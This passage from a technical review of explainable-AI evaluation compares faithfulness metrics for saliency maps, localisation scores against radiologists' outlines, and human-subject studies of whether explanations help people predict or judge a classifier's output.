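A good replacement should remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the usual replacements did well on both. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. With some replacements, the network confidently assigned a class even to images containing nothing else.

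Tests that fill the removed region with realistic content from a generative model can underrate a faithful map. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generative model paints in more snow. The prediction barely changes, so the map gets a bad score.

Picard and colleagues instead construct a replacement image for each network. They keep the average strength r of each spatial frequency in the dataset and search for the phases φ that minimise

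‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

where F⁻¹ turns frequencies back into an image and h gives the activations entering the network's last layer. If these activations are zero, the image gives the last layer nothing on which to base a prediction. This replacement had a better balance of removal and familiarity than the others. Part of that success is built in, because the search minimises the activations that produce the class scores, and the removal measure uses those same scores. A better balance also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

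### Seven methods on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The dataset had 1,022 scans, including 116 reserved for testing. Two of the methods use only attention weights. The other five, which include Grad-CAM, use gradients and can explain a particular class.

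For those five, the team ran deletion with four replacements. Black and white patches had intensities outside the range of the test scans. Minimum patches used the lowest intensity in the scan. Attention masking changes no pixels, but stops the transformer from using the removed patches at all. These are the areas under the confidence curve, where lower is better:

| Method | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
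|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

(The paper gives two scores for GMAR with attention masking. The lower one has the same confidence interval as Grad-SAM's, so it may be a copying error.)

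With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. A classifier that is equally confident in three classes gives each 0.33, so the first few black patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice because it removes a patch without replacing it with anything artificial. That is a good argument, although a transformer may also behave unusually when most of its patches are missing.

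The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead the other methods throughout. They swap first place, but by at most 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The replacement mainly changed how clearly the test separated good maps from bad ones.

The ranking changed more when Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. They did this to make the comparison fairer, because an attention map is the same for every class and is therefore at a disadvantage in a test that tracks confidence in one class. With attention masking, averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area (lower is better) from 0.336 to 0.475, so it went from beating the map from the last attention layer, which scored 0.407, to losing to it. Averaging is only one way to make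 a map class-agnostic, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best.

The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for faithfulness, because an explanation should reflect whatever the model does, including its mistakes. This follows from the definition of faithfulness, but they acknowledge that their ranking of methods may not carry over to a stronger model.

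### Removing the least important pixels first

A faithful map should also identify pixels that hardly matter. Researchers test this by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, and a slower fall in the output is better. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) removed pixels in both orders, highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, on a network that classified small CIFAR-10 photos. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels.

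When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they were replaced with a random colour. When the least important pixels were removed first, the ranking was roughly reversed. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best, and gradient times input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues trace part of this reversal to negative scores. SHAP and gradient times input give the lowest ranks to pixels that count against the class, so the test removes those first. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but confidence was already above 0.99 for 59% of the photos, so it could hardly rise. On the 1,600 photos with confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random. The edge detector benefited because it ranks large areas of uniform colour lowest, and replacing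 these with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

They also checked whether the ranking stayed the same across photos, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every photo gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The average ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method's map is most faithful for a new photo. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) also use ideas from psychometric testing to check how reliable such metrics are.

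A positive correlation between two tests doesn't always mean they agree. For SHAP, the drop from removing the top pixels had a correlation of 0.77 with the drop from removing the bottom pixels, but a large drop is good in the first test and bad in the second. The correlation is probably positive because some photos are easier to disrupt than others. The study covers one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as evidence that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

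### Deliberately spoiled explanations of tabular data

Tabular data allow a more direct check. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used a logistic regression on artificial data and treated each feature's weight times its value as the correct attribution. They then shuffled the attributions among a growing share of the cases, so that more cases had attributions from other cases. A good metric's score should get steadily worse as that share grows.

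One study tested three metrics. Ablation alters features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The prediction gap adds a little noise to the top k features and measures how far the prediction moves. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes produced by other methods, without running the model on altered inputs. As the share of cases with the wrong explanation grew, only the ablation score got steadily worse. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until half of the cases had the wrong explanation, and the prediction gap went up and down.

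The prediction gap may have failed partly because adding the same noise to every feature of a linear model measures the weights, while the correct attributions in this experiment were weights times values. The gradient and gradient times input differed in the same way on the bank's score. Bottleneck distance has a deeper flaw, which Barr and colleagues point out. It gives better scores to explanations that resemble the others, so if most of the candidates are bad, a bad one will probably score best.

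On one artificial and four public datasets, the three metrics agreed little about which combination of method and baseline was most faithful. In one example, Barr and colleagues used the prediction gap to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients on a spam filter. The best baseline depended on k, and the theory doesn't determine which k is right. Examples of the opposite class scored best for k up to 11, a sample of the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median for larger k.

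Results also depend on how the test treats categories. If a category such as home ownership is split across several yes-or-no columns, a test can change one column and leave the others, creating an applicant who both owns and rents. In experiments by Barr and colleagues, ablation curves that should have fallen steadily did not when the team treated the columns separately, but they came closer to doing so when the team treated each category as one feature.

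### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to photos, 3D medical scans and point clouds, which are objects described by points in space. With three datasets and three networks for each kind of data, this makes 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness. These are some of the ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

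| Method | Removing patches | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| LRP | 15 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Attention weighted by LRP | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| LIME | 16 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 |

(Sufficiency here means that images with similar maps get the same predicted label, which differs from the measure of that name for text.)

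Occlusion does well when the test removes patches and badly when it removes a few pixels at a time. Klein and colleagues explain that occlusion computes its scores by hiding patches, so the patch test nearly repeats the method. Occlusion gives every pixel within a patch the same score, so it does worse in finer tests.

Metrics that work in similar ways rank methods similarly. Deletion, insertion and a third test that removes pixels step by step were positively correlated, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues designed to give consistent rankings, was negatively correlated with these three, so a test's own consistency doesn't guarantee that it agrees with other tests.

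Some methods' ranks varied more across faithfulness tests than others' did. Klein and colleagues checked whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. For images, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients (which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines) met this criterion in most cases. Occlusion, gradient times input and DeepLIFT met it in only about 27% of cases.

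They recommend ranking the methods on every metric and reporting the average rank with its spread. The spread is useful, but the average counts similar tests several times. Their main practical advice is to start with Expected Gradients, which they describe as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Their own table contradicts this for point clouds, where Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected from random ranks.

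LIME and KernelSHAP may have ranked low on images because Klein and colleagues gave them only ten samples per explanation. A standard 224-pixel image divided into their 16-pixel squares has 196 squares, and ten samples can't determine 196 scores. With the same ten samples, LIME had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds, even though it scored each point separately and an object can have over a thousand points. This result is as much a reason to doubt the point-cloud tests as to prefer LIME. LATEC has no random attribution for comparison, so a high rank shows only that a method beat the others.

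### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, propose a way to reconcile the conflicting tests. In their opening example, they rank the gradient, LRP and Integrated Gradients with two replacements and two removal orders:

| Replacement | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
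|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Realistic fill from a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last, depending on what replaces the removed features and the order of removal. Changing only one of these reverses its position, but changing both leaves the ranking the same.

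Blücher and colleagues explain this pattern with the curve for a random removal order. A large area under that curve means the model still recognises the image after losing many random pieces. The curve for removing the most important pieces first can then fall well below the random one, so this test can separate good maps from bad ones. If the area is small, the output collapses whichever pieces are removed first, and removing the least important pieces first is more informative. The black patches on the breast scans fit the second case.

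The area under the random curve also shows how much each design choice matters. Across the settings tested for a ResNet-50, it varied by 0.188 with the replacement, 0.074 with the number of pieces, 0.055 with the model and 0.037 with the shape of the pieces. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe kept recognising photos with many grey patches, while an older ResNet-50 did not.

Their measure, symmetric relevance gain, combines the two removal orders:

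gain = area with least important first − area with most important first

The gain is the area between the two curves, so larger is better. (One formula in the paper reverses the directions of the two separate measures.) Blücher and colleagues found that the gain ranked methods consistently across 40 combinations of replacement, pieces and model.

Picard and colleagues retested the gain on a ResNet-50 with 12 attribution methods and 10 ways of replacing pixels, and found its rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues tested only replacements that remove little information.

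The bank's score shows a more basic limit of the gain. When removed features are replaced with zeros, removing years in the job first gives a gain of 3.75 − 3.25 = 0.5, and removing savings first gives −0.5. Replacing them with averages reverses the signs. The gain can correct for a replacement that makes the output collapse too early or too late, but it can't reconcile zeros with averages, because they correspond to different questions.

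### What a fair report contains

As with infidelity, the question should determine the replacement in advance, so a bank that compares applicants with the average should replace values with averages. The replacement also has to suit the data, as the flood-mapping study found when its network took random noise for water. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind an attribution, and a faithfulness test needs similar disclosure:

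- the output it tracks, such as the probability of the predicted class, and whether the maps explain that class;
- the replacement, the size of the pieces, the removal order and the share of the input removed;
- the settings of every attribution method, including its baseline and number of samples;
- the score of a random ranking and, for images, of an edge detector;
- how often each method wins on individual cases, as well as the averages;
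- results from a second replacement and from a test that works differently, including any reversals;
- the score of attributions that the analyst has deliberately spoiled, for instance by shuffling them among cases.

The random ranking should remove pieces of the same size and shape as the maps do. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that isolated missing pixels can lower a network's output regardless of the information they carried. Compared with a smooth Grad-CAM map, scattered random pixels may therefore look more important than they are.

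Small differences between methods also need a paired comparison. Because all the methods explain the same cases, the analyst can subtract one method's score from another's for each case and put a confidence interval around the average difference. If the interval includes zero, the analyst should report that the test didn't distinguish the two methods. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, presents Meta-Rank, an open platform for comparing results across six network designs and four image datasets. A hospital shouldn't choose a method based only on a ranking that changes between networks.

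## Comparing explanations with expert annotations

A hospital can ask radiologists to outline the disease on each scan and then check how much of each saliency map falls inside the outline, instead of altering images and rerunning the model. This measures the map's plausibility. Whether it is also evidence about the map's faithfulness depends on what the model uses to make its predictions.

### Scoring a map against an outline

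Suppose a saliency map has 16 cells and a radiologist has outlined the four in the middle, shown in bold:

| | Left | Centre left | Centre right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Upper middle | 0 | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.2 |
| Lower middle | 0 | **0.6** | **0.4** | 1.0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The pointing game uses only the cell with the highest score. If that cell lies inside the outline, the map counts as a hit, and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit. Here the cell with the highest score, 1.0, is just outside the outline, so the map misses.

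Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure from the malaria study, depends on the threshold that turns the graded map into a highlighted region:

IoU = |highlighted ∩ outlined| / |highlighted ∪ outlined|

With a threshold of 0.5, the map highlights four cells, three of them inside the outline. Together the two regions cover five cells, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.60. The IoU rises to 4/5 = 0.80 at a threshold of 0.3 and falls to 1/5 = 0.20 at 0.75. Many studies use Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best separates a map's high values from its low ones.

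The energy-based pointing game needs no threshold. Like the watermark tests, it measures the share of the map's total score that falls inside the marked region, here 2.5/4.0 = 0.63. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity relevance mass accuracy in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

As in those tests, the chance level depends on the size of the region. This outline covers a quarter of the image, so a randomly placed peak would hit it 25% of the time and a uniform map would have an energy score of 0.25.

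Size also limits IoU. A highlighted region ρ times as large as the outline can't score above 1/ρ, even if it covers all of the outline. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) drew boxes around the highlighted regions of chest X-rays. With class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, the median box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's, which limits the IoU to 0.17. With Grad-CAM, it was 2.80 times as large, which limits the IoU to 0.36.

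Part of the excess comes from the coarse grid on which these methods work. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) combined maps from network layers of different resolutions. The hit rate rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest.

### Chest X-rays and a human benchmark

A map's score is easier to judge next to a person's score on the same image. CheXlocalize, a benchmark published in 2022, allows this comparison for chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to create the reference. To set the human benchmark, three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

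Its developers tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on groups of 30 networks. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for IoU and 66% for the hit rate, and the maps did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Good classification didn't guarantee good localisation, even for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The networks detected these very well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.969, but the map's peak fell on the device only 36% of the time.

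For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. This is probably because the two groups of radiologists drew the edges of a diffuse finding very differently, which made the reference uncertain, and not because Grad-CAM locates consolidation better than a radiologist does.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied the benchmark to networks trained on X-rays from another hospital, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. Results varied widely between findings. The DenseNet's map hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time on NIH X-rays, but hit thickening of the lung's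 lining only 5% of the time on X-rays from Vietnam.

An enlarged heart is easy to locate because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Qiu measured how much of a score comes from such regularities by keeping the size of each predicted box but shifting it, placing it at random, or fixing it at the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, one of these controls was right every time under a lenient criterion, which required a tenth of the predicted box to lie inside the radiologist's. Leaving out this finding lowered the average accuracy of class activation mapping from 0.49 to 0.42. On CheXlocalize, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM each beat the best control on only two of eight findings, while individual radiologists beat it on four to seven. Analysts reporting localisation scores for scans taken in a standard position should therefore include a fixed box for comparison.

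### Mammograms and lymph nodes

In 2022, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, compared LIME, RISE and SHAP on a network that classified mammograms as benign or malignant. For each of 56 test images, they took the pixels in LIME's six most important segments and the same number of top pixels from the other two methods. LIME and RISE shared 28% of these pixels on average, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. Only 9.5% were common to all three. (If the six segments covered a tenth of the image, random maps would share 10% in pairs and 1% across all three.)

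Two radiologists also rated the explanations of ten images, from 0 for complete disagreement with their own view to 3 for complete agreement. Neither gave any explanation a 3. These are the average ratings:

| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did slightly better than the others. But this holds only for the first radiologist's ratings, since the second's favour SHAP. The two radiologists gave the same rating in 17 of 30 cases. Ten images are enough to show that all three methods did badly, but too few to show which was best.

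The study attributes the importance given to the background to the explanation methods rather than the network, because the network classified 96% of the test images correctly. This inference is weak because the network may really have used the background. All three methods marked it as important on the same images, usually those with irregular breast shapes. However, all three also hide parts of the image, and the artificial edges this creates may have affected them in the same way. Editing only the background would help to distinguish these possibilities.

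A larger comparison comes from digital pathology. In work published in June 2026, da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, explained three networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node tissue. Pathologists had outlined the tumour in 2,847 of the patches. The table gives the IoU for the most accurate network, and a faithfulness score averaged over all three networks, which is the mean drop in probability as the top pixels are replaced:

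| Method | IoU with pathologists | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME on square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

SHAP ranks third by overlap and first by faithfulness, so the choice between SHAP and GradCAM++ depends on whether overlap or faithfulness matters more. The overlap ranking was the same under three ways of setting the threshold.

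The labels in this dataset make the overlap harder to interpret. A patch counts as cancerous only if there is tumour in its central 32 by 32 pixels, a ninth of its area, but the pathologists' outlines include tumour anywhere in the patch. If tumour filled a patch and a network used only the centre, as the labelling rule allows, a perfectly faithful map would have an IoU of 1/9, or 0.11, while a map that highlighted the entire patch would score 1.

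The study also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and the overlap of its maps, and presents this as indirect evidence that the networks learned real signs of disease. The calculation uses 15 combinations of method and network but only three networks, with AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.987, so adding a fourth could easily change the result.

### What a score says about the map and the model

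When a map misses the lesion, either the map is wrong or the model uses something else. Akter and colleagues studied networks that distinguished three types of brain tumour on MRI slices from a public dataset. The second explanation is a serious possibility here, because earlier research had shown that the type can be predicted from parts of these images outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, the standard network was right about 95% of the time, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the tumour in only 7% of slices, and only 3% of the map's total score lay inside it.

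The faithfulness tests don't show which explanation is right. In the deletion test, where a lower area is better, the area was 0.07 for pituitary tumours, 0.39 for gliomas and 0.69 for meningiomas, which suggests that the badly localised maps were the most faithful. In the insertion test, where a higher area is better, pituitary tumours also had the lowest area, at 0.43, which suggests the opposite. The network may lose confidence in a pituitary tumour whenever anything in the image changes.

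Chapagai and colleagues tested two networks whose results suggest the opposite possibility, that a reasonable model can have a poor map. The networks had similar AUROCs on the Stanford X-rays, 0.824 and 0.803. But for findings that the networks detected, Grad-CAM hit the outlined region 69% of the time on the DenseNet and 15% on the transformer. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps also agreed poorly with its LIME and SHAP maps, which agreed fairly well with each other, so Chapagai and colleagues treat Grad-CAM as a weak method for that network.

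A high score can be equally misleading. A radiologist's outline, submitted as a saliency map, would get a perfect IoU while containing no information about the model. Qiu's method, PACE, also relies partly on information from outside the model. It multiplies a class activation map by a second map that shows where an X-ray looks unusual compared with the same position in other people's X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network that never saw a disease label. In an exploratory analysis, PACE improved strict overlap on two collections of X-rays, but it was the least faithful to the classifier of the three methods tested, as measured by occlusion.

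Training a model to produce tidier maps can have a similar effect. Akter and colleagues added a training objective term that favours Grad-CAM maps that move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The hit rate rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the score inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third removal test stayed at 0.57. They conclude that better localisation shouldn't count as evidence of better faithfulness.

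Because every score has two possible explanations, researchers may be tempted to choose the convenient one. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* (2025) presents a few well-placed Grad-CAM maps as "compelling evidence" that its network learned legitimate disease patterns, but attributes the low average IoU with experts' outlines, 0.08, to the coarseness of the maps. A comparison that counts good matches in favour of the model and bad ones only against the map cannot reveal a model that relies on the wrong part of the image.

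### When localisation is the right test

The objection doesn't apply when the analyst knows that the model relies on the marked region. Zhou and colleagues ensured this by using planted watermarks. On real scans, an analyst can cover the lesion with nearby healthy tissue and check that the prediction changes, then alter the surroundings and check that it doesn't. On images that pass both checks, a map that highlights a different region is probably wrong.

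Even then, the model may need only part of the outlined area. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) notes that the boxes radiologists draw on chest X-rays often contain mostly normal tissue. A map that marked only the disease would have a low IoU, but it would still score a hit and have most of its energy inside the box. The pointing game and the energy score are therefore fairer when the annotations are rough.

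Localisation is also the right test when a map is meant to direct a reader's attention. A radiologist who has to confirm a small nodule needs to find it quickly, whatever evidence the network used. PACE's low faithfulness matters less for this purpose, though a detector trained on outlines would be an obvious alternative. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) looked for a faster substitute for occlusion maps of prostate tissue and asked an expert to review 87 slides with maps from two related methods, CAM and HiResCAM. The expert judged that both highlighted cancer patterns and that CAM also highlighted patterns of non-cancerous tissue, which is useful to someone checking a negative result.

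A map that points to a plausible place doesn't show that the finding is real. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. The team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this concentration separated correct flags from false ones. For the DenseNet on the NIH X-rays, it did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.484, compared with 0.646 for the network's own confidence. On the Vietnamese X-rays, concentration reached 0.618 and confidence 0.685. Adding concentration to a confidence-based error detector calibrated on the NIH X-rays made almost no difference or made the detector worse.

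This measure is looser than overlap with a lesion, but overlap can't be measured for a false alarm because there is no lesion to outline. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm usually comes from something inside the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as sensible as the map for a correct detection. They did not test how radiologists would respond to such maps.

Annotations can therefore help to choose a method if every method explains the same model and images, and if either the model is shown to use the outlined regions or the map only has to guide a reader. They can't help to choose between maps meant to explain different things about the same region. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that fur texture may explain why a classifier chose husky over shih-tzu but not why it chose dog over cat. The same map would match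 an outline of the whole animal equally well, whichever choice it was meant to explain.

In other cases, comparing explanations with annotations mainly tests the model, and the test is only as reliable as the attribution method. *ReViT-RF* uses IoU and the pointing game to check that its lung tumour classifier attends to the nodules and not to irrelevant structures. The analyst should use a method that has already passed control tests on that type of network, and should treat a low score as a reason to edit the images rather than switch to a method that highlights the tumour.

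## Testing explanations with people who have a task to do

A saliency map can match a radiologist's outline without helping anyone read the scan. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers give people a task, show the explanation to some of them, and compare their performance with everyone else's. The task may be to predict the model's output, judge whether that output is right, or make the decision the model is meant to support.

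### Tasks and controls

In forward simulation, people study some of a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predict its output for new inputs. The new inputs must differ from the explained ones because an explanation can reveal the model's output. For example, a LIME explanation often comes with a predicted probability.

In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of the input. An applicant rejected by a bank faces the same problem when wondering whether more savings would have changed the decision. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this task to compare attributions put into words with the reasons language models give for their own answers.

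Both tasks measure how well people understand the model, but few people have to predict a model's output at work. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting the model's output, called forward simulation, didn't predict how much explanations helped with a real task. Spotting the model's errors is closer to real use, and application-grounded tests have people make the real decision.

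The control group should see everything except the explanation. In a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise the study because no group saw the predictions alone, so the whole gain may have come from the predictions.

A placebo explanation is a stricter control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanations it gave doctors for ten cases, without telling them. If shuffled explanations help as much as real ones, the benefit doesn't come from the explanations' content.

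### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME and four other methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the other predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted its output for the new cases again. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

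With the forward and counterfactual tests pooled, LIME raised accuracy on the income data from about 71% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2 to 20 points. On the film reviews, the gain was 1 point, with an interval of −9 to 11. None of the other four methods produced a clear gain on either dataset, although one that compares a case with a typical example helped in the counterfactual test.

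The evidence for LIME is weaker than its p-value of 0.014 suggests. The study tested ten combinations of method and dataset, and a standard correction for ten comparisons requires a p-value below 0.005. Students also always saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may account for part of the gain, though probably not all of it, since students with the other methods gained at most 5 points on the same data.

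*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the students with a machine-learning model that learns to do their task. After 16 training cases, this simulated user was right 94% of the time with LIME and 82% without, a gap much like the students'. A simulated user is an inexpensive way to check whether an explanation contains useful information, but it can't show whether people will notice or understand that information.

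In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran the largest test of forward simulation on images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or 30 per condition. Each person saw only one kind of map, which rules out the practice effect. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and maps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps.

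A method's utility is the accuracy of people who studied its maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied no maps. For Grad-CAM on wolves and huskies, accuracy in the three rounds was 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1%, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9% without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average is 1.34. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no maps:

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
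|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The wolf classifier relied on the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. The leaves came from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape, and the foxes came from two species that the model often confused. The placebo was a map of visually striking regions, computed without the model. It didn't help on any task, so the gains on the first two tasks came from what the real maps showed.

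The best method depended on the task. The plain gradient tied for last among the six methods on wolves and huskies, but tied for first on leaves. No method helped with the foxes, a task with two possible answers that people without maps got right only about 60% of the time.

### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to decide whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw a map of the most prominent object, made by a separate network, or three similar training photos from the predicted class. These are the average accuracies:

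| Shown in addition | ImageNet photos | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM did no better than the map of the prominent object, which contains no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, people who saw similar photos or Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw neither.

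The classifier got two thirds of the images in this test wrong, half of those because the team had altered the pixels to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also weighted the results for unaltered photos by how often each kind of case occurs in the full datasets. On ImageNet, people with heat maps reached up to 89%, compared with 85% for people shown only the classifier's confidence and 81% for a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. The gain also appeared with the map of the prominent object, so much of it may have come from directing people's attention. On dogs, people with heat maps did worse than the fixed rule.

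The share of wrong predictions matters because an explanation can make people accept more predictions, both right and wrong. Suppose it raises the acceptance of right predictions from 80 to 90% and of wrong ones from 30 to 50%. If the model is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises from 78 to 82%. If the model is right half of the time, their accuracy falls from 75 to 70%. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. Readers can apply a study's result to a model with a different error rate only if the study reports both.

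*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured separately how often people believed right and wrong predictions. It included 19 studies with 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be interpretable. For bird species, people who saw Grad-CAM maps believed 72% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They hid the species names so that people couldn't use their own knowledge, which meant a group without explanations would have had nothing to judge by. The study had no such group, so it can't show how much of the belief the maps caused.

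In a harder task, people saw four possible predictions with their explanations and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they were right 71% of the time when the classifier's own prediction was correct. When it was wrong, which is when people most needed the maps to help, they were right only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) adapts both tasks for a pilot study of four methods, including Grad-CAM. Its 33 participants give 99 answers per method and task, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

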